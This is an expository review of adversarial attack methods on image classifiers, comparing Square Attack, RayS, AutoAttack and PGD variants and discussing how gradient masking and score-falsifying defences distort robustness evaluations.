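*Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) describes one way margin loss can mislead a gradient attack. The gradient of this loss is the sum of two parts, one that raises the best wrong class's score and one that lowers the true class's score. If the two parts point in opposite directions, the larger one determines the attack's direction. For example, brightening a pixel might lower the true class's score steeply at first and the wrong class's score slightly, so the attack would brighten it. If the true class's score soon levels off while it is still the higher of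 the two, the attack gets stuck at an image the network classifies correctly, even if darkening the pixel would have caused an error.

Imbalanced gradients can't be the whole explanation, because Square Attack does not follow gradients. It compares the loss before and after a full-size change, yet it came within half a point of margin-loss PGD on all three networks. The two attacks may have got stuck for different reasons, but a simpler explanation is that the margin was a poor guide to which images were close to an error. This agrees with Chen and Gu's argument.

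The other hard-label attacks support this reading as well. HopSkipJump also looks for a nearby boundary, but it uses estimated gradients instead of searching over sign patterns. On the network with standard adversarial training it was a weak attack and left accuracy at 76.8%, 26 points above PGD. On Adversarial Interpolation it left 70.5%, almost five points below PGD on cross-entropy. Its ADBD figures also rank the five networks in the same order as those from RayS:

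| Training method | ADBD, RayS | ADBD, HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 0.040 | 0.064 |
| Standard adversarial training | 0.038 | 0.060 |
| Adversarial Interpolation | 0.031 | 0.049 |
| Feature Scattering | 0.030 | 0.048 |
| SENSE | 0.029 | 0.044 |

HopSkipJump is a much worse search than RayS, with distances about one and a half times as long, but it still identifies the same three networks as the weakest. Restricting the search to sign patterns was therefore not necessary to detect that these networks were less robust than they appeared under PGD.

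### Stopping before the corner

RayS can also succeed at points that SignHunter never tests. During its first pass, SignHunter changes every pixel value by the full ε. RayS accepts an error at any distance up to ε, including one that disappears before the ray reaches the corner. If the newer defences had trained their networks to classify images correctly at the corners but not along the rays leading to them, RayS would have an advantage over both sign searches.

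However, PGD can stop anywhere in the box, and it did no better than the sign searches with the same loss. With cross-entropy, it did worse than SignHunter on both Feature Scattering and Adversarial Interpolation. Being able to leave the corners was therefore not enough by itself. Chen and Gu could have tested how much it mattered for RayS by extending each successful perturbation to the full ε and counting how many still fooled the network, but they report no such test.

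Results from Croce and Hein further weaken this explanation. They ran PGD with several fixed step sizes on the same three defences and on a network with standard adversarial training. One step size was 2ε, the full width of the box. A step of that length takes any pixel value with a nonzero gradient to an edge, wherever it starts in the box. PGD then jumps from corner to corner, which makes it a sign-pattern search that uses gradients. Each run had 100 steps and five restarts, and the table gives the remaining accuracy.

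| Training method | Cross-entropy, step ε/4 | Cross-entropy, step 2ε | Margin loss, step ε/4 | Margin loss, step 2ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 44.83 | 46.46 | 45.82 | 47.47 |
| SENSE | 58.24 | 51.29 | 55.90 | 50.26 |
| Feature Scattering | 66.79 | 57.31 | 55.30 | 48.59 |
| Adversarial Interpolation | 71.42 | 62.52 | 66.61 | 57.87 |

Jumping between corners made PGD about 1.6 points weaker on the standard network but 5.6 to 9.5 points stronger on the newer networks. The newer networks evidently have many adversarial examples at corners that PGD doesn't reach with smaller steps.

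This is some of the most direct evidence on the 2019 question, because both runs use the same loss, gradients and number of steps. It doesn't isolate the effect of the corners, though, since the jumps are also eight times as long. Croce and Hein suspect that these defences distort the loss so much that following it in small steps fails, and they liken PGD with steps of 2ε to an informed random search. On that view, the long jumps helped because they let the attack escape from places where the gradient is misleading, and the fact that they ended at corners was incidental.

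### Forty thousand queries

The query budget is a poor explanation for the gap between RayS and the other sign searches. Chen and Gu give a single limit of 40,000 queries for the experiment, and it seems to have applied to SignHunter and Square Attack too. HopSkipJump, the other attack that did surprisingly well on a newer network, needed many more than 40,000 queries to come close to RayS on the established networks, if it could at all.

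RayS probably didn't need all its queries either. Its accuracy and distance curves level off after about 10,000 iterations. A first pass through every block size, down to single pixel values, takes 7,167 flips for a CIFAR-10 image, plus the queries for binary searches. So most of the gain seems to come during or soon after the first pass.

The budgets are harder to compare against PGD, since a gradient contains far more information than a label. But more steps of the same kind would not have closed the gap. Going from 20 to 100 steps lowered accuracy on the newer networks by at most 2.4 points with either loss. Croce and Hein's runs with steps of ε/4 used 500 gradients per image and, even with margin loss, left accuracy between 55% and 67%.

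### Gradient attacks that went lower

If RayS did better because it searched over signs, continuous attacks should have remained weaker whatever their objective. Croce and Hein tested the same three defences with AutoAttack, a fixed suite of three gradient attacks and Square Attack. One of the gradient attacks is Auto-PGD with a new loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR). This loss divides the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying all the scores by a constant leaves it unchanged, so inflated scores alone cannot weaken the attack.

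The suite also contains FAB, a gradient attack that, like RayS, looks for the smallest change that causes an error. The table orders the attacks roughly from weakest to strongest on these networks and includes RayS for comparison. A targeted attack tries each of the nine wrong classes in turn.

| Attack | SENSE | Feature Scattering | Adversarial Interpolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack, 5,000 queries | 61.30 | 59.12 | 66.88 |
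| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 56.64 | 64.42 | 71.40 |
| Auto-PGD, DLR, untargeted | 48.41 | 48.96 | 49.40 |
| RayS | 42.5 | 44.5 | 46.9 |
| FAB, untargeted | 38.88 | 40.84 | 40.36 |
| FAB, targeted | 35.41 | 38.48 | 38.99 |
| Auto-PGD, DLR, targeted | 35.93 | 37.29 | 37.54 |
| All of AutoAttack | 34.22 | 36.64 | 36.45 |

Gradient attacks with a better objective reduced accuracy more than RayS did. Targeted Auto-PGD left accuracy 6.6 points lower than RayS did on SENSE, 7.2 on Feature Scattering and 9.4 on Adversarial Interpolation. The full suite reduced accuracy even further.

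The comparison isn't exact, because Croce and Hein used all 10,000 test images and an ε of 8/255, about 1% larger than Chen and Gu's. Both groups also ran margin-loss PGD with steps of about ε/4, which gives some idea of how much these differences matter. Their PGD figures differ by at most 2.3 points on any of the three defences, even though Croce and Hein also used restarts. The gap between targeted Auto-PGD and RayS is much larger.

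FAB is especially useful for judging Chen and Gu's explanation because it minimises distance, like RayS, but moves continuously and uses gradients. Its untargeted version left accuracy 3.6 to 6.5 points lower than RayS did. Minimising distance therefore works at least as well without restricting the search to sign patterns, and these networks' gradients contain enough information to find the adversarial examples.

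Changing the loss also helped PGD. With the same five restarts, Auto-PGD left Adversarial Interpolation at 69.36% accuracy with cross-entropy, about 64.4% with margin loss and 49.40% with untargeted DLR. DLR divides the margin by another gap between scores, and this lowered accuracy by 15 points on this network. Untargeted DLR still left higher accuracy than RayS on all three defences, and only the targeted version beat RayS.

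Targeting lowered accuracy by about 12 points on each network. The targeted attack had nine runs and the untargeted attack had five, but four extra runs are unlikely to explain such a large drop. An untargeted margin attack raises the score of whichever wrong class currently scores highest, and that class may not have the nearest boundary. Targeting the classes one by one avoids making this mistake early on. RayS also avoids it because it counts any wrong label as crossing the boundary, and untargeted FAB avoids it by considering the boundaries with all the wrong classes at each step.

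The developers of the three defences had reported robust accuracies of 57.23% for SENSE, 60.6% for Feature Scattering and 68.7% for Adversarial Interpolation. AutoAttack lowered these by 23 to 32 percentage points. For TRADES and the standard adversarially trained network in Croce and Hein's tests, the drop was only about three points, to 53.08% and 44.04%.

The three newer networks that Chen and Gu tested had looked like the most robust of the five under PGD with cross-entropy. Under both RayS and AutoAttack, they were less accurate than the two established networks. But their accuracy was still about 8 to 10 points higher under RayS than under AutoAttack.

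## Square Attack and its part in the AutoAttack suite

In *Square Attack* (2019), Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues picked blocks at random, whereas SignHunter works through them in a fixed order and the greedy search measures each block before changing it. On Inception-v3, an ImageNet network with ordinary training, their attack needed an average of 197 queries when it succeeded, compared with 471 for SignHunter and 722 for the greedy search. It also lowered the accuracy of some hardened networks further than white-box attacks had. Croce and Hein then made it the only gradient-free part of AutoAttack, so many published robustness figures now depend partly on a search over signs.

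### From stripes to squares

Square Attack starts by covering the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. Within a stripe, each colour channel moves by +ε or −ε at random. Andriushchenko and colleagues chose this pattern because convolutional networks are particularly sensitive to it. The stripes alone fooled VGG-16, an ImageNet network with ordinary training, on at least half of the images.

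At each step after that, the attack picks a random position for a square and a random sign for each colour channel. It sets every pixel in the square to that channel's sign, queries the network, and keeps the change if the margin loss rises. Otherwise it restores the old signs. For example, if part of one row has the signs + − − + and the new square covers the middle two pixels with a plus, the candidate is + + + +, and testing it takes one query.

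When the perturbation of a pixel changes sign, the pixel moves by 2ε, from one edge of its range to the other. Every candidate is therefore a corner of the box, however long the attack runs.

The squares shrink on a fixed schedule. The attack's one setting, p, is the share of the image that each square covers at the start. With a budget of 10,000 queries, this share halves after 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 queries. If p starts at 0.8 on a CIFAR-10 image, the squares are first 29 pixels wide, then 20, 14, 10, 7, 5, 4, 3 and finally 2. They can start at any pixel and overlap earlier squares, whereas SignHunter and the greedy search use a fixed set of blocks.

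### Why squares suit convolutional networks

The first layer of a convolutional network slides small filters, often 3 by 3 pixels, across the image. A perturbation can change a filter's output most if it covers every pixel the filter sees at that position. Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that, among shapes with a given area, a shape as close as possible to a square fully covers the largest number of filter positions. With an area of 36 pixels and a 3-by-3 filter, a 6-by-6 square covers 16 positions, a 4-by-9 rectangle 14 and a 3-by-12 rectangle 10.

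The proof concerns only the largest change that the shape allows. To reach it, the signs inside the square would have to match the signs of the filter's weights, but Square Attack uses a single sign per channel. A filter whose weights sum to zero in each channel, such as an edge detector, doesn't respond to the inside of such a square.

Neighbouring gradient entries often have similar values, which is a better argument for using one sign throughout a block. If 100 pixels in a block have equal slopes, giving them all the same sign adds 100 equal contributions. With random signs, most contributions cancel, and the net effect is about that of 8 pixels.

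The strongest evidence comes from an experiment that changed one design choice at a time. It tested each variant on 1,000 images against an ImageNet network with ordinary training, setting ε to 0.05 of the brightness range.

| Pixels changed at each step | Signs | Starting pattern | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered | Random for each pixel | Stripes | 401 | 48 |
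| Scattered | One per channel | Stripes | 339 | 53 |
| Square | Random for each pixel | Stripes | 153 | 15 |
| Rectangle | One per channel | Stripes | 93 | 16 |
| Square | One per channel | Random | 91 | 26 |
| Square | One per channel | Stripes | 73 | 11 |

All six variants search only the corners and eventually fooled the network on every image, but the slowest needed more than five times as many queries as the fastest. Restricting the search to plus and minus signs therefore explains only part of Square Attack's speed, because the choice of which signs to change together also made a large difference.

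### What the convergence analysis covers

Andriushchenko and colleagues also prove a convergence result for random search. Let g be the quantity to minimise, which here is minus the margin loss. After T steps, the smallest expected gradient size along the way is at most

( 2 / (aγ√T) ) · ( g(x₀) − g(x_T₊₁) + ½bKγ² ),

where g(x_T₊₁) stands for its expected value. K limits how fast the gradient can change, γ sets the size of the steps and b limits their length. The number a measures how far an average step moves along any given direction. For large T, the bound falls in proportion to 1/√T, so four times as many queries halve it.

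Square Attack does not meet the condition on a. If the slopes alternate between +1 and −1 in a chessboard pattern, they cancel inside any 2-by-2 square, so changing the whole square has no effect on a linear loss. The condition holds if each pixel in the square gets its own random sign, as in the third row of the table, but that variant is slower.

The result also assumes a smooth loss and no limit on the perturbation, but ReLU networks are not smooth everywhere and the attack has to stay in the box. A small gradient is not the right target within the box either, because the best point on a linear loss is a corner, where the gradient is as large as anywhere else. The analysis makes random search more plausible in general, but it doesn't guarantee that Square Attack finds a good corner.

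### Wins over white-box attacks

The next table lists the cases where Andriushchenko and colleagues compared Square Attack with white-box attacks on defended networks. Figures are accuracies in percent. The MNIST rows use ε = 0.3 unless stated otherwise. ε is 16/255 for the two logit defences on CIFAR-10 and 8/255 for post-averaging.

| Target | PGD, one run | Many restarts, or best published white-box result | Square Attack |
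|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues' network, MNIST | | 88.13 | 88.25 |
| TRADES, MNIST | | 93.33 | 92.58 |
| Mądry and colleagues' network, MNIST, Euclidean limit of 2 | 79.6 | 59.8 | 16.7 |
| Clean logit pairing, MNIST | 62.4 | 4.1 | 6.1 |
| Logit squeezing, MNIST | 70.6 | 5.0 | 2.6 |
| Clean logit pairing, CIFAR-10 | 2.8 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Logit squeezing, CIFAR-10 | 27.0 | 1.7 | 7.2 |
| Post-averaging, CIFAR-10 | 88.4 | | 15.8 |
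| Post-averaging, ImageNet | 76.1 | | 0.4 |

For the first two rows, Square Attack made 50 runs of 20,000 queries each, or up to a million queries per image. On the network of Mądry and colleagues, it beat PGD with 50 restarts by more than a point but still finished 0.12 points behind the best white-box attack. Gradient-based attacks could find the adversarial examples on this network if they searched hard enough, so Square Attack beat PGD mainly because PGD was a weak baseline.

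On TRADES, Square Attack beat the best white-box result by 0.75 points, again partly because the baseline was weak. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and five restarts, using about 500 gradients per image, later lowered robust accuracy to 93.14%, below the previous white-box best. Square Attack was still 0.56 points ahead, and these figures don't show whether more restarts would have closed the gap.

Square Attack's results are unlikely to be due to a lucky random seed. In ten single runs on 1,000 images, the network of Mądry and colleagues had an average accuracy of 87.0% under attack, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. The number of queries for successful attacks varied more, averaging 299 with a standard deviation of 47.

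Gradient masking explains the third row. The network was adversarially trained against per-pixel changes, and PGD under a Euclidean limit was still improving after 100 restarts. A single run of Square Attack with 10,000 queries reduced accuracy to 16.7%. The Euclidean version of Square Attack removes the perturbation from one window of the image and uses the freed length to strengthen another, so pixels change by many different amounts and the attack isn't a sign-pattern search. The restriction to plus and minus seriously handicapped SignHunter, which had to spread the Euclidean limit evenly over all pixels and left accuracy at 95.9%.

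Clean logit pairing and logit squeezing constrain the network's raw scores during training. Both mask gradients, and one run of Square Attack with 20,000 queries beat one run of PGD on all four networks. The masking was incomplete, since PGD with 10,000 restarts on MNIST or 100 on CIFAR-10 lowered accuracy further than Square Attack did on three of the four. SignHunter also searches corners, but it left accuracy on the two MNIST networks at 62.1% and 65.7%, almost as high as a single PGD run did. Evidently, a search over signs can get stuck on these networks about as badly as PGD does, depending on how it chooses the signs.

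The post-averaging defense averages a network's outputs over random points around the image. PGD barely affected the ImageNet version, which had 77.3% accuracy without an attack. This suggests gradient masking, but an attack that averaged its gradients over the randomness might have done much better. Andriushchenko and colleagues compare Square Attack only with PGD here, so we can't tell whether PGD failed because the gradients were misleading or because it was badly adapted to the defense.

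### The four attacks in AutoAttack

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack because developers often tuned attacks poorly when they tested their own defences. The suite has no settings to tune and combines four attacks:

- Auto-PGD on cross-entropy, one run of 100 steps
- Auto-PGD on the targeted DLR loss, 100 steps for each of nine wrong classes
- FAB, targeted at the same number of classes, with 100 steps each
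- Square Attack on the margin loss, one run of 5,000 queries

Auto-PGD starts with steps of size 2ε, which aim at corners of the box. Each step moves three quarters of the way to the chosen corner and adds a quarter of the previous move. In a 100-step run, Auto-PGD can halve the step size at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. Once the steps are smaller, it can settle anywhere in the box.

The DLR loss removes a weakness of cross-entropy. If z_y is the true class's score and z₍₁₎, z₍₂₎, z₍₃₎ are the scores in descending order, the untargeted version is

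DLR = −( z_y − highest wrong score ) / ( z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎ ).

For scores of 5, 3 and 1, with the true class first, the loss is −2/4 = −0.5. Multiplying all the scores by 100 would leave this loss unchanged but make the gradient of the cross-entropy loss round to zero in single-precision arithmetic. The targeted version replaces the highest wrong score with the target's score and, in the denominator, subtracts the average of the third- and fourth-highest scores from the highest.

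On one CIFAR-10 defence, Auto-PGD on cross-entropy reduced accuracy only from 81.30% to 79.67%, because the gradient was zero for almost every pixel. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, reduced it to 47.99%, but targeted DLR, which follows gradients of a different loss, was stronger, reducing it to 41.16%. Dividing the scores by a constant also made PGD on cross-entropy far more effective.

The loss mattered more than the step rule on average, too. Across 43 networks trained for the per-pixel limit, Auto-PGD with five restarts reduced average accuracy to 54.00% with cross-entropy, 49.46% with margin loss and 48.53% with untargeted DLR. With the same loss, the best fixed-step version of PGD was only 0.8 to 1.9 points weaker.

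FAB looks for the nearest misclassified input by treating the boundary between the true class and a wrong class as locally flat. Its untargeted version needs the gradient of every class's score at each step, which is impractical with ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so the suite uses the targeted version.

### Ahead on MNIST, behind on colour images

Croce and Hein ran each of the four attacks separately on the same 43 networks. The table shows how often Square Attack left the lowest accuracy, and how far its result was from that of the best of the three gradient attacks.

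| Images | Networks | Square Attack strongest | Tied | Behind | Lead or deficit, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 9 | 8 | 1 | 0 | Ahead by 0.6 to 5.6 where strongest |
| CIFAR-10 | 31 | 1 | 0 | 30 | Ahead by 11.9 once, otherwise behind by 6.2 to 88.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | Behind by 4.6 and 5.8 |
| ImageNet | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Behind by 19.1 |

Five of the eight MNIST networks where Square Attack was strongest had adversarial training of some kind. Two others had training designed to give provable guarantees. Of the 33 networks where it was behind, about 25 had adversarial training, depending on how broadly one defines it. Its deficit on those 25 ranged from 4.6 to 37.7 points, with a median of 9.5. For example, the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had an accuracy of 53.10% under Square Attack and 44.28% under targeted Auto-PGD. The three defences that RayS exposed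 are among those with the largest deficits.

The MNIST results need some care because the targeted gradient attacks were weaker there than the untargeted ones. Croce and Hein knew this but kept the targeted versions because they worked better on other images and Square Attack was stronger than either version on MNIST. Restarts also helped the gradient attacks considerably. The next table covers the five adversarially trained MNIST networks, and both Auto-PGD columns use cross-entropy.

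| Network | Auto-PGD, one run | Auto-PGD, five restarts | Square Attack, 5,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 93.60 | 93.14 | 92.97 |
| Mądry and colleagues | 90.57 | 89.40 | 88.56 |
| Fast FGSM training | 86.68 | 84.74 | 83.07 |
| Margin maximisation (MMA) | 94.58 | 93.51 | 91.42 |
| Training on generated attacks | 94.05 | 92.45 | 88.00 |

Giving the gradient attack five restarts instead of a single run cut Square Attack's lead by between a quarter and three quarters. Much of the lead on TRADES therefore came from a weak gradient baseline. On the last network, Square Attack was still 4.5 points ahead, which could mean that the gradients were misleading or that five restarts were too few.

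MNIST may also suit the search for two simpler reasons. With 5,000 queries, the attack can make more than six per pixel value on MNIST but fewer than two on CIFAR-10. The usual MNIST box is also almost ten times as wide (0.3 of the brightness range instead of 8/255), and the gradient at one point is a less reliable guide across a wider box.

On one of the networks with provable guarantees, Square Attack reduced accuracy to 93.97%. A verified lower bound shows that no attack could reduce it below 93.32%, so Square Attack was within 0.65 percentage points of the best possible result.

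Square Attack was much less successful on randomised defences, whose output changes from one query to the next. In the seven cases where Croce and Hein report its result, it was 30 to 70 points behind Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss. For one case, they averaged each comparison over 20 queries and cut the search to 1,000 steps. The other six involve three versions of one defence in which randomness had little influence. They attacked one version without averaging and reused the adversarial examples on the other two.

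### Last in line, with 5,000 queries

Standard AutoAttack runs the attacks in the order listed above, each only on the images that the earlier attacks failed to break. Square Attack comes last, so its reported successes include only images on which all three gradient attacks failed.

On the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, running Square Attack last hides most of what it can do. Square Attack alone fooled the network on 9.97% of the test images, compared with 7.96% for the best gradient attack alone and 10.03% for the whole suite. If Square Attack ran last, it would add at most 2.07 percentage points to the total. If it ran first, the three gradient attacks together would add only 0.06 points.

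The order matters less on the other images because Square Attack added little. On the 33 networks where Square Attack was behind, the suite's final figure was at most 2.2 points below the best gradient attack's. On 17 of them, the difference was at most 0.03 points, or three images in 10,000. These differences are upper limits on Square Attack's contribution, since the weaker gradient attacks also contributed to them.

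The 5,000-query budget further reduces Square Attack's contribution. Croce and Hein used the schedule meant for 10,000 queries without rescaling it, so the attack stops before the last two reductions in square size. Its squares never get smaller than 4 by 4 pixels on CIFAR-10, or 25 by 25 on a 224-by-224 ImageNet image. The 19.1-point deficit on ImageNet may therefore be due more to the budget than to the search over corners.

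A larger query budget helps more on some networks than on others. On the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, raising the budget from 5,000 queries to a million lowered accuracy by only 0.31 points. The effect was much larger on the one CIFAR-10 network where Square Attack was the strongest attack. That network uses k-winners-take-all, which keeps only the largest activations in a layer and makes the network's output jump as the image changes. Square Attack reduced its accuracy to 20.44% with the standard budget. With 10,000 queries and ten restarts, it reduced accuracy to 8.0% on a sample of 500 images. The suite's figure of 18.50% was therefore probably about ten points too high.

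Square Attack needs no gradients, so it would probably catch a defence whose robustness came entirely from masking them. But on networks with usable gradients it typically overestimates robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by several points, so a defence that masks its gradients could appear that much more robust than it is. This weakens a common argument for trusting AutoAttack. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), for example, reasons that obfuscated gradients are unlikely to inflate its results, partly because the suite includes a gradient-free attack.

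Some researchers reduce the budget further. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) gives Square Attack 2,000 queries and the gradient attacks ten steps with five restarts, and relies on the combination to rule out masking. With the unscaled schedule, the squares would still be 7 by 7 pixels on a 32-by-32 image after 2,000 queries. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) keeps Square Attack but drops FAB for being much less effective, and cuts Auto-PGD to 40 steps. Its accuracies are about half a percentage point higher than those on the RobustBench leaderboard.

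Later gradient attacks have also outperformed the full suite. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* describes an attack that chooses starting directions that worked on earlier images and stops early on images that seem too hard to attack. The paper reports lower robust accuracy than existing methods on all of nearly 50 defences, with about a tenth of the iterations. *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation* lets the perturbation leave the allowed box temporarily, and reports a higher success rate than AutoAttack on 105 robust models.

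## When a gradient-free attack exposes misleading gradients, and when it does not

Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs of masked gradients, one of which is a black-box attack that beats a white-box one. Carlini and colleagues apply this test to individual images as well as to averages. Suppose PGD fools the network on 50 images out of 100 and a sign-pattern search fools it on 30 others. The averages look normal because PGD succeeds more often, but PGD missed adversarial examples for 30 images.

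The search may also beat PGD only because the PGD run was too short, as happened when the greedy search narrowly beat 20 steps of PGD. This is the easiest explanation to rule out, and Carlini and colleagues recommend checking that doubling the number of steps does not fool more images.

### What can go wrong with a gradient

Athalye and colleagues distinguish three faults in the gradient itself and give a repair for each. In the first, part of the defence has no useful derivative. Suppose a defence rounds every brightness value to the nearest multiple of 16 before passing the image to the network. Values of 118 and 119 both become 112, so the gradient is zero and PGD does not move. A sign-pattern search with ε = 8 can change 118 to 126, which rounds to 128, and the loss changes. The repair, called BPDA, applies the rounding when computing the network's output but ignores it when computing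 the gradient.

Gradients can also vanish or explode, for example in a defence that repeatedly processes its own output. The attacker can then often rewrite the problem in terms of another variable whose gradients behave normally. A saturated softmax has a similar effect, which changing the loss or rescaling the scores can fix.

The third fault is randomness. If the defence adds fresh noise to each input, a single gradient reflects only one draw of that noise. Expectation over transformation (EOT) addresses this by averaging the gradients from many draws. The noise also affects a sign-pattern search, because the difference between two losses may come from the noise instead of the changed pixels. Carlini and colleagues say randomised models are the most common kind on which gradient-free attacks fail. A gradient attack and a sign-pattern search can therefore both fail on such a defence, in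 which case comparing them does not reveal the fault.

All three repairs keep the attack continuous. Athalye and colleagues used them to break six defences completely, reducing each one's accuracy to 9% or less. These figures exclude any adversarial training that the developers had combined with the defences. A black-box attack that outperforms a gradient-based one can reveal the fault, but the attacker may not need a black-box search to exploit it.

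### Binary networks and the size of the scores

*Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks* (Gupta and Ajanthan, 2020) studied networks that store each weight as +1 or −1 to save memory and time. These networks seemed surprisingly robust without adversarial training. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8, 20-step PGD left a ResNet-18 with binary weights at 27.0% accuracy, while the ordinary version fell to zero. Twenty random restarts lowered the binary network's accuracy only to 17.9%.

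For cross-entropy, the gradient with respect to the image is a product,

gradient = (p − y) · J,

where p holds the predicted probabilities, y has a 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere, and J holds the slopes of the scores. A saturated softmax makes p − y almost zero, and the whole product with it. With two classes and scores of 200 and 0, for example, the wrong class has a probability of about 10^−87, which single-precision arithmetic rounds to zero.

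Gupta and Ajanthan multiply all the scores by a positive number β before the softmax. This doesn't change the order of the classes, so the network makes the same predictions. With β = 0.01, the two scores become 2 and 0, the wrong class gets a probability of about 12%, and the gradient reappears. A very small β would shrink the slopes too far, so they offer two methods for choosing β. One sets the average strength of the slopes to 1, then lowers β further if the true class's probability is still within 0.01 of 1. The other tries a range of values and picks the one that makes the gradient most sensitive to changes in the image.

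The next table gives accuracies for ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10. The rescaled PGD column uses the first method.

| Network | PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | Square Attack | Rescaled PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.00 |
| Binary weights | 26.98 | 0.00 | 0.41 | 0.00 |
| Binary weights and activations | 8.57 | 6.32 | 21.45 | 0.03 |
| Adversarially trained | 48.73 | 49.00 | 54.05 | 47.17 |
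| Adversarially trained, binary weights | 41.34 | 40.85 | 46.67 | 40.76 |

With binary weights alone, the diagnostic works. Square Attack beats PGD by more than 26 points, and the PGD result is wrong. Rescaled PGD improves on ordinary PGD while taking the same kind of steps through the same box, so continuous search was not the problem. Since PGD uses only the gradient's signs, Gupta and Ajanthan infer that rescaling turns some zero entries into nonzero ones. With ten classes, β also changes how much each wrong class contributes to the gradient, which may account for part of the gain.

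The network with binary weights and activations is a counterexample to the diagnostic. Square Attack does worse than PGD there, as it would on a network with healthy gradients, so anyone relying on the comparison would have accepted the figure of 8.57%, when the true figure is at most 0.03%. The error can be much larger. A VGG-16 network, also with binary weights and activations, kept 78.01% accuracy under PGD but only 0.01% under rescaled PGD.

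Gupta and Ajanthan detected the masking with other checks. Running PGD for more steps did not strengthen it, and adversarial examples computed from an ordinary network's gradients fooled the binary network more often than PGD run directly on it. A third check, raising ε, showed nothing unusual.

The scale of the scores was only a small problem on the adversarially trained networks. Rescaling lowered accuracy by just 0.6 to 1.6 points, and Square Attack already left accuracy more than five points higher than ordinary PGD did.

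### Ensemble everything everywhere

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) claimed high robustness without adversarial training. Its defence turns each CIFAR image into four copies at resolutions from 32 by 32 down to 4 by 4 pixels, adds noise, small shifts and changes of colour and contrast, and gives the stack to one network. Simple classifiers then make predictions from the network's intermediate layers as well as the last. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had noticed that when an attack changes the last layer's prediction from dog to car, predictions from the earlier layers usually remain dog.

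A rule called CrossMax combines the layers' predictions. It subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, then subtracts each class's highest remaining score across the layers, and finally takes a middling value for each class, such as the median or the third highest. Take three layers with these scores, and use the median:

| Layer | Cat | Dog | Cat, after subtraction | Dog, after subtraction |
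|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 | −4 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | −2 | 0 |

Cat wins with a score of 0 to dog's −2. The dog score comes entirely from layer 2, and the cat score is a layer's top score minus itself, which is always 0, so a small change in layer 1 or 3 has no effect on the result. The gradient therefore gives no information about how to change those layers' predictions. If the network took the plain average, all three layers would contribute to the gradient.

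The best version combined three such networks. It reached 71.88% accuracy under attack on 128 CIFAR-10 images and 48.16% on 512 CIFAR-100 images, compared with 73.71% and 42.67% for the leaders on RobustBench. Fort and Lakshminarayanan used all four AutoAttack components, including Square Attack, during development. The 71.88% and 48.16% figures come from AutoAttack's version for randomised models, which runs two kinds of Auto-PGD and does not search over signs.

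For *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, a group that included Croce and Hein trained single networks with the released code and attacked 100 images from each collection. The plots of the loss were full of spikes. With the randomness fixed, the surface became much smoother, which pointed to noise as one obstacle. They then strengthened PGD in stages:

| Attack | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 |
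|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| + computed on a copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| + EOT | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| + more steps, more EOT draws and a hinge loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best of this attack and an adapted Auto-PGD | 10.9% | 13.6% |

The second stage replaced CrossMax with a plain average, computed adversarial examples on that copy and tested them on the real defence. This lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by another 21 points, which suggests that CrossMax had mainly made adversarial examples harder to find with gradients rather than removing them. The adapted Auto-PGD used the same copy and averaged 100 draws of the noise per gradient. It started in a box three times the permitted width and narrowed it to the permitted size in two stages.

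With 100 images, the standard error of the final figures is about three points, far too small to explain drops of 51 and 34 points. The evaluation did not cover the larger combined networks behind the 72% claim because they weren't public. Every improvement over AutoAttack came from a continuous attack. Standard PGD with 500 steps produced the first 8 points on CIFAR-10 and the first 13 on CIFAR-100, and adapting the attack to the defence produced the rest.

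The first version of this evaluation had a serious error. Each stage of the attack measured the ε limit from the previous stage's output instead of the original image, so the changes could add up. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, reported changes of up to 160/255 where the limit was 8/255, and argued that the defence keeps some robustness under properly limited attacks. The corrected attack saves its images to disk, and a separate program checks them against the original defence.

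### Defences that falsify the scores

Comparing attacks can mislead in the other direction too. Some defences are designed to stop attackers who can only query a network for its scores. *Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) describes several that leave the predicted class unchanged but distort the numbers that a search compares. The true class's lead is its score minus the highest score of any wrong class, and the attacker wants to push that lead below zero.

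An earlier defence, AAA-linear, divides the possible leads into intervals of length 6 and reverses the order within each. When a change cuts the true lead from 5 to 4, the reported lead rises from 1 to 2, so the search rejects a change that brought it closer to success. AAA-linear raised accuracy under Square Attack from 1.6% to 73.4% on 1,000 ImageNet images that an ordinary WideResNet-50 classifies correctly, with ε at 0.05 of the brightness range and 2,500 queries.

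An attacker can respond by searching for higher displayed leads instead of lower ones. Fu and colleagues let Square Attack switch direction whenever it had made no progress for a while, and accuracy fell to 22.2%. A later version of the defense, AAA-sine, makes the displayed lead rise in some stretches and fall in others, but the same tactic still lowered its accuracy from 52.4% to 36.8%.

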